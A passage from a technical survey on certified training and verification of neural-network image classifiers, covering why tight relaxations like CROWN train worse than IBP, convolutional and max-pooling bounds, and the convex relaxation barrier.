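| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (same bounds as Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The relaxation hBox replaces the output of each unstable neuron with its interval, as IBP does, but treats linear layers and stable neurons exactly. IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 29.0%, CROWN-IBP 24.3%, DeepZ 22.8% and hBox 20.0%, while CROWN ran out of memory. CROWN-IBP beat IBP, 41.1% to 40.4%, on the remaining combination, a fully connected network for images of clothing.

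Looseness cannot be an advantage in itself. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies with the same weights. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent finds worse weights when it uses the tighter relaxations. When they also loosened IBP deliberately, certified robustness on MNIST fell from 85.4% to 73.4% as they raised the looseness parameter from 0.01 to 2.

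#### Jumps in the loss

Their first explanation is that some bounds change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Consider the function ReLU(s + w) + 1, where s lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. The ReLU's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. If w is between −1 and 0, CROWN chooses α = 0 (as it does here for the tie at w = 0) and gets a lower bound of 1. If w is just above 0, CROWN switches to α = 1 and the bound becomes w. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, although the function's true minimum stays at 1.

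At w = 0.01, the gradient shows that raising w slightly will raise the bound slightly, but it does not reflect the much better value just to the left. Such jumps can occur at any neuron where u = −l, and a large network has many of these neurons.

hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. If two neurons both compute ReLU(s + w), their difference is always zero. While they are unstable, hBox bounds the difference below by −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1, both neurons become stably active and the bound jumps to 0.

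IBP has no jumps because it uses only linear operations, absolute values and ReLUs, which are all continuous. DeepZ has none either, because its slope u/(u − l) tends to 1 as l rises to 0 and to 0 as u falls to 0, matching the slopes in the two stable cases.

#### Sensitivity to the weights

The second explanation covers DeepZ. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and study each bound as a function of δ. With IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two expressions in δ, and the next layer adds up many such ratios with different denominators. Putting them over a common denominator raises the degree of the polynomials, and each further layer raises it again. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Functions of this kind can have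 many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

In this account, each of the four tighter relaxations has a defect, since hBox is discontinuous, DeepZ is sensitive, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both defects. Jovanović and colleagues got the same ranking with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers. But five relaxations that differ in many ways are weak evidence about which property explains the ranking, and Jovanović and colleagues say the effect of each property is hard to measure separately.

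### Making tight relaxations trainable

Balauca and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by removing the defects. They replace the loss L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights, by its average over small random changes to the weights,

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σξ),

where ξ is Gaussian noise and σ sets its size. They prove that the average has no jumps and is infinitely differentiable, as long as L does not grow too fast, and that local optima become less sharp.

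In the example with ReLU(s + w) + 1, the smoothed CROWN bound with σ = 0.25 falls as w rises from 0 to about 0.28. Gradient ascent from w = 0.01 now moves left, towards the region where the bound is 1. On a small convolutional network, smoothing with σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, σ = 0.00005 removed it, and σ = 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

Balauca and colleagues estimate the average by sampling because it can't be computed exactly for a real network. One of their methods, PGPE, evaluates only the loss at randomly changed weights. The other, RGS, also uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. The certified accuracies below come from their main illustration. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. DeepPoly has the same bounds as CROWN.

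| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, tighter relaxations rank higher, as expected if the shape of the loss caused the paradox. But the practical gain is small. DeepPoly with RGS beats ordinary IBP training by 0.65 percentage points, and every training step requires several evaluations of a bound that takes much more compute.

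The paradox also weakens at small ε. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically for good training settings for four methods, including the full CROWN-IBP procedure, which can shift gradually from the hybrid bound to plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP did best when it kept much of its weight on the hybrid bound, reaching a certified accuracy of 60.94% and a standard accuracy (on unperturbed images) of 76.33%. The highest certified accuracy they list for plain IBP was 55.99%, with a standard accuracy of 69.18%. At ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP did best when it ended almost entirely on IBP.

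### Regularisation and its price

Another explanation is that IBP training produces networks on which IBP is no longer very loose. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that IBP training improves "propagation tightness", meaning how little precision the intervals lose from layer to layer, while training with other relaxations does not. This is compatible with the explanation based on jumps and sensitivity, since minimizing IBP's smooth loss leads to such networks.

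But the constraint on the weights also limits what the network can learn. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at 8/255, and it classified 73.55% of unperturbed images correctly. A network of the same design trained partly with IBP reached only 53.69%. The PGD-trained network also withstood a strong attack on more images, 41.99% compared with 36.69%. But a leading verifier could not prove the PGD-trained network robust on any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each, whereas the verifier certified the other network on 35.84% of the test set.

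A 2020 theorem cited by Jovanović and colleagues establishes that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. It does not show that training will find such networks. However, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) reports a result by Baader and colleagues that even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) exactly. IBP is looser, so it cannot give exact bounds for these networks either.

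Newer training methods reduce the pressure from IBP by mixing in adversarial examples. SABR (2023) first finds an adversarial example with PGD and then applies IBP to a smaller box around it instead of the whole input set. MTL-IBP (2024) minimises

α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the PGD example),

where α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, not a slope. Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss any more. This does not affect the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

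Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, changes the adversarial term but keeps the IBP term. It first trains a teacher network against PGD, then trains the final network so that its class probabilities on adversarial examples match the teacher's on the unperturbed images.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The most recent figures come from Ladner and colleagues, whose competition report describes six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN tested each one on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The next table compares their results with AD-CERT, the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues found on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes), and SortNet, a network without ReLUs in which changing every input by at most ε changes each output by at most ε. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network.

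| Dataset and ε | Network or method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| | MTL-IBP, wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| | MTL-IBP, wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
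| | MTL-IBP, wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The wide CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 may be higher than its certified accuracy of 60.28%, because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images. At 8/255, better verification would help much less. AD-CERT's network withstood a strong attack on 36.69% of images, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 percentage points to this network's certified accuracy.

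Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned plain IBP and reached 35.35% certified accuracy and 50.98% standard accuracy. MTL-IBP, a newer method, reached 35.27% and 54.18%, a gain of about three points in standard accuracy and none in certified accuracy. The gains were much larger at 2/255, where IBP reached 55.54% certified and 71.40% standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached 64.54% and 79.87%.

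Kaulen and colleagues also warn that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings using results on the test images. They did the same in their main experiments so that others could compare the numbers. When they chose settings using images held out from the training data, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse for every method. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, but the published percentages probably overstate how often these networks would be provably robust on new images.

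## Convolutional networks

Most of the image classifiers in the last few tables are convolutional, although the derivations so far use a matrix product for every linear step. A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds a bias. Each output is therefore a linear function of a few inputs, with the same weights at every position. Ehlers treats such a layer as ordinary linear nodes with shared weights, and Wong and Kolter let each W stand for a matrix or a convolution, so every earlier bound applies unchanged.

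Writing out a convolutional layer as a full matrix is wasteful. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 inputs. A layer with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and zero padding to preserve the image size, has 32,768 outputs but only 864 weights. Its matrix would have about 100 million entries, of which fewer than 1% are nonzero.

### A filter on four pixels

Let x₁ to x₄ be pixels between 0 and 1. The filter (1, −1) produces the pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₄, each between −1 and 1. Let F be the sum of their ReLU outputs. We want to find the maximum of F.

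Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU by 1 and therefore F by 3. F cannot reach 3, because x₁ − x₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 0, while x₂ − x₃ = 1 requires x₂ = 1. The true maximum is 2, at (1, 0, 1, 0).

For the triangle bound, we replace each ReLU by its upper line, (z + 1)/2. This gives a constant of 3/2 and a coefficient of ½ on each pre-activation value. The next step multiplies (½, ½, ½) by the transposed matrix, which sends each coefficient back to the two pixels it came from, multiplied by the filter's weights:

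- the first ½ becomes (½, −½, 0, 0);
- the second becomes (0, ½, −½, 0);
- the third becomes (0, 0, ½, −½).

The sum is (½, 0, 0, −½). This operation is a transposed convolution, which uses the same filter as the forward pass but spreads each number over a window, whereas the forward pass combines a window into one number. Deep-learning libraries already provide it because backpropagation through a convolutional layer uses it too.

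The middle pixels have cancelled, which leaves

F ≤ 3/2 + x₁/2 − x₄/2 ≤ 2.

The triangle bound is exact for four pixels because the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives pre-activation values of 1, −1 and 1, where the upper line touches the ReLU. With five pixels, no input reaches the triangle bound, which is 2.5. The interval bound is 4 and the true maximum is 2. In general, for n pixels, the interval bound is n − 1, the triangle bound is n/2, and the true maximum is n/2 rounded down.

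### Receptive fields and patches

A hidden neuron depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, so a backward pass that starts from it has zero coefficients everywhere else. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, give the size of the nonzero region. If the coefficients at one layer fill a square w neurons wide, then one step back through a filter of width f gives a square of width

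(w − 1)s + f,

where s is the stride, the distance the filter moves between neighbouring outputs. A pass from a single neuron starts with w = 1. Going back through a 3-by-3 filter and then a 2-by-2 filter, both with stride 1, gives widths of 3 and 4. The region always includes every channel, and its location follows from the neuron's position and the strides.

An implementation can store one small dense block of coefficients per neuron, called a patch, along with its position. Each backward step applies a transposed convolution to every patch. Neurons at different positions share a filter but cannot share a patch, because the ReLUs behind them have different pre-activation bounds and therefore different slopes.

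For the layer with 32,768 neurons, a full matrix of coefficients on an equally large earlier layer would have more than a billion entries. After one step through a 3-by-3 filter, each neuron's patch has 288 entries, or 9.4 million for the whole layer. After two steps, each patch has 800 entries. The saving shrinks with depth, and after 16 such layers the patch is 33 pixels wide, wider than the image. Patches also do not help a pass that starts at a fully connected layer, though such layers usually have far fewer neurons.

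Müller and colleagues save more work by running interval arithmetic first and skipping the backward pass for neurons that it already proves stable. Their verifier, GPUPoly, computes the same bounds as DeepPoly. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons, the median time per image was 309 seconds for DeepPoly on a CPU and 4.54 milliseconds for GPUPoly on a GPU. GPUPoly took about 34.5 milliseconds on a 34-layer network with 967,000 neurons. A general-purpose implementation of CROWN on the same hardware ran out of memory on most of the networks they tested.

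CROWN-IBP fits in memory because it runs the backward pass only for the final margins. The next table shows how many images each method certified.

| Network and training | ε | Correctly classified | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 88,000 neurons, ordinary training | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 |
| CIFAR-10, 230,000 neurons, DiffAI (another certified training method) | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 |
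| CIFAR-10, 230,000 neurons, CROWN-IBP training | 8/255 | 4,540 | 3,289 | 3,298 |

The full backward pass helps most on the normally trained network, where interval bounds on the hidden layers are useless. On the network trained with CROWN-IBP, it verifies nine more images.

### CNN-Cert, block by block

*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) had earlier extended linear bound propagation to the usual parts of a convolutional network without expanding them into matrices. It gives linear lower and upper bounds on each block's output, each written as a convolution whose weights may vary with position.

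The basic block is an activation followed by a convolution. Suppose the activation σ lies between two lines,

α_L(y + β_L) ≤ σ(y) ≤ α_U(y + β_U).

As in backsubstitution, an upper bound uses the upper line for the filter's positive weights W⁺ and the lower line for its negative weights W⁻, so the coefficient on each input is

W⁺α_U + W⁻α_L,

and the constant is the bias plus the sum of W⁺α_Uβ_U + W⁻α_Lβ_L over the window. The lower bound swaps U and L. If the block's input comes from another convolution, substituting it gives a convolution with a wider filter, and repeating this leads back to the image. CNN-Cert computes each hidden layer's l and u in the same way, then finds the largest ε it can certify by bisection.

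#### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values during training to keep their mean and spread under control. Once training is over, the statistics are fixed and the step is just

y = γ(z − μ)/s + β,

with constants γ, μ, s and β. The verifier multiplies the coefficients by γ/s and adjusts the constant, without any loss. During training the statistics depend on the whole batch of images, so training against a bound has to treat them as constants.

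Networks with batch normalisation can be harder to certify. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) notes that batch normalisation centres pre-activation values near zero, where ReLUs are most likely to be unstable. The paper reports that it could improve convergence but made the bound worse. In Boopathy and colleagues' experiments on a four-layer MNIST network, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0492 without batch normalisation and 0.0105 with it. The smallest successful attack also shrank, from 0.1488 to 0.0785, so part of the difference comes from the network itself rather than the bound.

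#### Residual connections

A residual block adds its own input to its output:

output = W₂σ(W₁a + b₁) + b₂ + a.

If A is the coefficient array that bounds W₂σ(·), the coefficients on a are AW₁ + I, where I is the identity. In the backward pass, the verifier propagates the output coefficients both through the block's layers and along the skip connection, then adds the results at a. For example, if a is between −1 and 1, then a − ReLU(a + 1) is always −1. Linear bound propagation finds this exact value because the coefficients 1 and −1 on a cancel, while interval arithmetic gives the range from −3 to 1.

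Wong and colleagues derive the same rule from duality, for networks in which any layer can feed any later one. In their construction, an operation f with input z contributes the term

min over z of ν·z − ν′·f(z)

to the dual bound, where ν′ is the multiplier arriving from the operation's output and ν the one passed on to its input. If f(z) = Wz + b, the minimum is finite only when ν = Wᵀν′, and it equals −ν′·b. If z feeds several operations, each subtracts its own term, so their multipliers add. Software can then assemble the bound for a whole network from a library of such rules, much as automatic differentiation assembles gradients.

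#### Speed and bound quality

Boopathy and colleagues compared CNN-Cert with Fast-Lin on five purely convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaging over ten test images. CNN-Cert certified an ℓ∞ radius 14% to 23% larger than Fast-Lin's. The gain came from choosing the slope of the linear lower bound separately for each neuron, as CROWN does. When given Fast-Lin's slopes, CNN-Cert certified the same radius as Fast-Lin.

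In the same ℓ∞ tests, CNN-Cert was 3.4 to 10 times faster than Fast-Lin with full matrices, but only 1.4 to 2 times faster than Fast-Lin with sparse matrices, so most of the speed-up came from leaving out the zeros. The largest reported speed-up, 366 times, was over a linear-programming method on the smallest network, where CNN-Cert took 2.33 seconds instead of 853 and its radius was 8% larger. A linear program is never looser than one backward pass with the same pre-activation bounds, so CNN-Cert's larger radius must have come from better pre-activation bounds.

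For m layers of n filters, each k by k, and an image r pixels wide, the running time grows as r²m⁶k⁴n³, compared with r⁶m²n³ for the equivalent fully connected network. The ratio of the first to the second is (mk/r)⁴. Since mk is roughly the width of the largest patch, the convolutional form is faster as long as patches are narrower than the image.

These methods were still far from practical on larger images in 2018. For a seven-layer network on TinyImageNet, CNN-Cert took about an hour and a half per computation and certified an average radius of 0.0003, while the attack needed a perturbation of 0.4773.

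### Random projections

The computation in Wong and Kolter's method grows with the square of the network's size, so patches alone were not enough for training. Wong and colleagues use a small number of random vectors to estimate the two quantities that take a lot of computation for each hidden neuron: ‖c‖₁, where c holds the neuron's coefficients on the input, and the sum over earlier unstable neurons.

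If the entries of a vector r are drawn independently from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, then c·r has the same distribution as ‖c‖₁ times a single Cauchy number. The absolute value of a Cauchy number has median 1, so the median of |c·r| over several draws of r estimates ‖c‖₁. Sending r forward through the linear steps gives c·r for every neuron in a layer at once, without forming any c.

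The other quantity needs one more step. With v the coefficient on an earlier unstable neuron and l that neuron's lower limit, max(v, 0) = (|v| + v)/2, and l is negative, so

Σ l·max(v, 0) = ½(Σ lv − Σ |lv|).

Computing the first sum requires one additional vector. The second is again a sum of absolute values, so the same estimator works after scaling the random entries by l.

The computation now grows in proportion to the number of hidden units. On one convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate took under a second with 4.2 million. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, training with 50 random vectors gave a guaranteed error rate of 4.99%, compared with 4.48% for exact training. The method also made larger networks trainable. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a residual network reached a guaranteed error rate of 46.11%, down from 80% in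 earlier work, with 31.72% error on unperturbed images.

#### Whether the estimate is still a guarantee

The median estimate can fall below the true norm, which makes l too high or u too low, and every later step then relies on an invalid bound. This is harmless in training, where the loss only has to guide the weight updates. The certificates use bounds computed exactly after training, when the computation needs less memory because there are no gradients to store.

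When the exact bound is impractical to compute, Wong and colleagues use one that holds with high probability. They replace the median with a geometric mean, enlarged by a safety factor. The certificate fails if any of its estimates is too low, and the small MNIST network has 6,572 of them, so each must be very reliable. To keep the total failure probability at 1%, they take the largest of ten independent geometric means, each from 200 random vectors. This takes 2,000 vectors in total, whereas computing ‖c‖₁ exactly for an MNIST image takes 784, one per pixel. The probabilistic bound can therefore save computation only on larger images or networks.

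#### Cascades

The lowest error rates in the paper come from cascades. Each later network in a cascade trains on the images that the earlier ones could not certify, and for each input, the first network to certify it is the one whose prediction is used. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, cascading lowered the reported robust error from 46.11% to 36.41%.

That figure does not bound the cascade's error under attack. Suppose the second network's prediction for an image is certified, so it is constant over the whole input set. The certificate does not guarantee that the cascade uses the second network everywhere in that set. At some perturbed image in the set, the first network may certify a different class, and the cascade will return that class.

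### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer returns the largest value in each small window, often 2 by 2. It is the one common part of a convolutional network, besides the activation, that is not linear. Let y = max zₖ, with each zₖ between lₖ and uₖ. Two simple bounds are

y ≤ Σ(zₖ − lₖ) + max lₖ,
y ≥ Σ(zₖ − uₖ) + max uₖ.

For the upper bound, let z_j be the largest value. All terms zₖ − lₖ are nonnegative, so their sum is at least z_j − l_j. Adding max lₖ, which is at least l_j, gives at least z_j. For the lower bound, let u_i be the largest upper limit. All terms zₖ − uₖ are zero or negative, so the right-hand side is at most z_i − u_i + u_i = z_i, which is at most y.

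Ehlers gives the upper bound in this form. Salman and colleagues print it as Σ(zₖ + lₖ) − max lₖ, with the signs of the lower limits reversed. If two inputs have limits −1 and 1 and both equal 0, the printed formula gives −1, although the maximum is 0. For the lower bound, they use max zₖ itself, which is equivalent to Ehlers's constraints y ≥ zₖ, and give Σ(zₖ − uₖ) + max uₖ only as a weaker linear bound.

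#### Tighter upper bounds

Salman and colleagues note that Ehlers's linear constraints for max pooling are not the tightest possible, although he describes them that way. For two inputs between 0 and 1, his upper bound on the output is y ≤ z₁ + z₂, which allows y = 2 at (1, 1). Adding the constraint y ≤ 1 gives the exact convex hull.

The running example m(x) = max(x₁, x₂) is max pooling over two inputs. Rewriting the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and relaxing the ReLU gave an upper bound of 1.5, so a verifier can lose precision by converting max pooling into ReLUs.

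A linear program can use all the constraints at once, but a backward pass needs a single linear upper bound. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that max pooling has no standard relaxation. Several papers have proposed one. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) compares linear upper bounds by their value at the centre of the input box, where lower is better. A linear function's average over a box equals its value at the centre, so the upper bound with the lowest value there also has the smallest volume between it and the true maximum.

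The verifier MaxLin, from *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), uses only one input in its upper bound. Let i be the input with the largest upper limit and j the one with the second largest. If l_i ≥ u_j, input i always wins and y = z_i. Otherwise

y ≤ u_j + (z_i − l_i)(u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i).

The right-hand side is never below u_j, so it is at least as large as every other input. It rises linearly from u_j at z_i = l_i to u_i at z_i = u_i, so it is also at least as large as z_i. At the centre it equals (u_i + u_j)/2. Any linear upper bound must be at least u_i at the corner where z_i = u_i and the other inputs are at their lower limits, and at least u_j at the opposite corner. Its value at the centre is the average of its values at these two corners, so no linear upper bound can be lower than (u_i + u_j)/2 there.

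The next table compares three upper bounds for a 2-by-2 window whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1. The true maximum is ½ when every input is ½, and it never exceeds 1.

| Method | Upper bound | At the centre | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehlers | z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ | 2 | 4 |
| CNN-Cert | ¾ + ¼(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| MaxLin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear upper bound with a low value at the centre does not always give the best bound on the margin, for the same reason that a relaxation with a small area does not for ReLUs. For max(z₁, z₂) with both inputs between 0 and 1, CNN-Cert's linear upper bound is ½ + z₁/2 + z₂/2 and MaxLin's is 1, and both equal 1 at the centre. MaxLin bounds the maximum itself more tightly, by 1 rather than CNN-Cert's 1.5. But for max(z₁, z₂) − z₁/2 − z₂/2, CNN-Cert gives an upper bound of ½, which is exact, while MaxLin gives 1.

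A verifier can use any zₖ, or any weighted average of them, as the lower line. The zₖ with the highest midpoint gives the highest value at the centre. *CAPM* (2024) instead uses the dual formulation and adds max pooling to the dual network.

In CNN-Cert's experiments on MNIST, LeNet, an early convolutional design, had an average certified ℓ∞ radius of 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without it. Yet the attack needed a larger change to fool the pooled network (0.1705 compared with 0.1240), so the loose pooling bounds are a likely cause of the smaller certified radius.

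### Network sizes

Because of weight sharing, the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a convolutional network is to verify. The largest residual network in Wong and colleagues' 2018 experiments had 4.2 million parameters but only 107,496 hidden units. By 2020, GPUPoly could handle networks with nearly a million neurons.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes leading verifiers as able to handle networks with millions of parameters. Ladner and colleagues list VGG-16 among the benchmarks for that year's competition. This standard ImageNet classifier has five max-pooling layers, about 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which supports convolutions, pooling and residual connections, was entered in every benchmark, but this does not mean it settled every instance. Certified accuracies near the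 top of the field still come from much smaller networks, such as the seven-layer CNN-7.

Verification software may not support every layer that the theory can handle. The network in the source-channel coding paper uses transposed convolutions in its forward pass to enlarge images. These are linear, so bounding them requires no relaxation, but α-CROWN did not support them. The paper therefore replaces each one with an upsampling step followed by an ordinary convolution and retrains the network, which reduced image quality by at most 0.35 decibels.

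## The limit of relaxing each neuron separately

The verifiers described so far choose slopes and multipliers differently and run at very different speeds, but they all relax each neuron separately. Salman and colleagues proved that none of them can give a tighter bound than the minimum of one linear program, and then measured how far this minimum is from the true value on trained networks. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

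### The exact claim

The limit applies to every method that bounds each activation below by a convex function and above by a concave one, over an interval [l, u] that contains the activation's input for every point in the input set. For an unstable ReLU, the triangle is the smallest region such bounds can enclose, so with the same l and u, no method of this kind can prove a higher margin than the triangle program. The equivalence theorems extend this result to dual methods, including those that start from the exact network.

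Methods in the class can still differ in their limits l and u. Solving linear programs for every neuron, layer by layer, gives the tightest limits that any of them can get. Salman and colleagues call this procedure, together with the final linear program for the margin, LP-ALL. IBP, Fast-Lin, CROWN and α-CROWN can at best match its bound on the margin.

The claim does not cover semidefinite relaxations, constraints that link several neurons, exact solvers, or methods that split the problem into cases. It also assumes that l and u hold on the whole input set. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, drops this assumption by adding the constraint that the property is violated, which can be enough to get past the limit even though each ReLU is still relaxed separately. Suppose we want to prove that m stays below 1.2 on the unit square. LP-ALL cannot do this, because its bound is 1.5. Now add the constraint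 x₂ + y ≥ 1.2, which keeps only potential counterexamples. Since y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, we get x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.4, so x₁ − x₂ must lie between −0.6 and 0.6. A new triangle with these limits gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, which narrows the limits to ±0.2. The next triangle would require x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2.2, which is impossible in the square, so there is no counterexample.

### How much the limit costs

Salman and colleagues compared LP-ALL with LP-GREEDY, which is Wong and Kolter's backward pass with its default slopes. They also ran PGD attacks and the exact MILP encoding, with a one-hour limit on the MILP solver. The computation took 22 CPU-years and involved around 100 million jobs, most of them linear programs for single neurons.

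The table gives bounds on the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some change of at most ε. All three networks classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | ε | PGD (lower bound) | MILP (range) | LP-ALL (upper bound) | LP-GREEDY (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
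| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the PGD-trained network, MILP proved that at least 65.63% of the test images are classified correctly and robustly, while LP-ALL proved this for only 38.41%. So for at least 27% of the images, a proof exists that no method in the class can find. Solving every linear program exactly gained about ten percentage points over the greedy pass, much less than the remaining gap of 27 points. The true gap may be larger, because the MILP solver ran out of time on some images.

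A second experiment compared the largest ε that each method could certify with the smallest ε at which PGD succeeded. On a small, normally trained convolutional network for MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.0150 with LP-GREEDY and 0.0189 with LP-ALL, while PGD first succeeded at an average of 0.0527. Across all the MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, PGD's radius was typically about 1.5 to 5 times LP-ALL's. For networks trained against the dual bound, the ratio was below 1.5.

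On CIFAR-10, LP-ALL's radius was typically 25% to 52% smaller than PGD's, and training against the dual bound did not clearly narrow the gap. This may be because those networks were trained at ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) but had average certified radii of 0.049 to 0.087, so the comparison involved perturbations well above the size that training had targeted. Untrained networks with random weights had gaps of 41% to 75%, so ordinary training does not explain why the relaxation is loose.

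The radius experiment is weaker evidence than the table. It used only ten images per network, and part of each gap may come from PGD missing closer adversarial examples. The search for LP-ALL's radius also had a tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius, and several of the reported improvements are exactly that size.

#### Small networks and newer ones

The theorem holds for networks of any size, but the gaps were measured on small ones. The networks in the error experiment had at most 500 hidden neurons, whereas Wong and colleagues had already trained one with more than 100,000 in 2018. We therefore cannot infer from the percentages how much certified accuracy a modern classifier loses because of the limit.

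Later results suggest that the problem persists. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained seven-layer convolutional networks against PGD for five combinations of dataset and ε. They ran MN-BaB, a complete verifier that uses joint constraints and branch and bound, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. In all five settings, it certified none of the first ten images. Ten images are a small sample, and the experiment did not test LP-ALL, but a single-neuron relaxation alone would be unlikely to succeed where MN-BaB failed.

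Two papers from 2026 still treat the limit as a practical obstacle. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* adds joint constraints for selected neurons to get around it, and *(DNN)²* notes that the gap can leave a query undecided even when the network is safe.

### Where the looseness comes from

Salman and colleagues identify three sources of error in the linear program: box domains, recursion and unstable neurons.

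#### Box domains

The program builds each layer's triangles from the box given by l and u, even if the layer's pre-activation values fill only part of that box. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let two neurons have pre-activation values

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

z₁ and z₂ both range from −2 to 2, so the upper sides of their triangles are (z₁ + 2)/2 and (z₂ + 2)/2. These add up to x₁ + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3 on the sum of the two outputs, although the true maximum is 2.

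The program keeps the equation z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which rules out the corner of the box where z₁ = z₂ = 2. But each triangle depends only on its own neuron's interval, so at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the program allows both outputs to be 1.5, although the true value of each is 1.

This error can be large even without recursion. One PGD-trained network had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, so its pre-activation bounds were exact. At ε = 0.1, the upper bound on its robust error was 60.14% with LP-ALL and 30.81% with MILP.

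#### Recursion

In deeper networks, errors in one layer widen the pre-activation bounds of the next. An intermediate method, LP-LAST, helps measure this effect. It takes the hidden layers' bounds from the greedy pass and solves only the final linear program exactly, so it differs from LP-ALL only in those bounds. The next table gives average certified radii for two normally trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer.

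| Hidden layers | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 |
| 9 | 0.0114 | 0.0119 | 0.0142 |

In the deeper network, most of the improvement came from better bounds on the hidden layers. LP-ALL still propagates the error from its own triangle relaxations. The median gap between its radius and PGD's was 46% with two hidden layers and 57% with nine. For PGD-trained versions of the same networks, the gaps were 33% and 64%.

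#### Unstable neurons

Each unstable neuron adds a triangle, and a larger ε makes more neurons unstable and enlarges the triangles. For the normally trained network in the first table, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.03 increased LP-ALL's upper bound on the robust error from 26.41% to 65.70%. MILP proved that the true error at 0.03 was at most 48.67%.

The three sources overlap, since the program is exact if there are no unstable neurons.

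### Training networks that suit the relaxation

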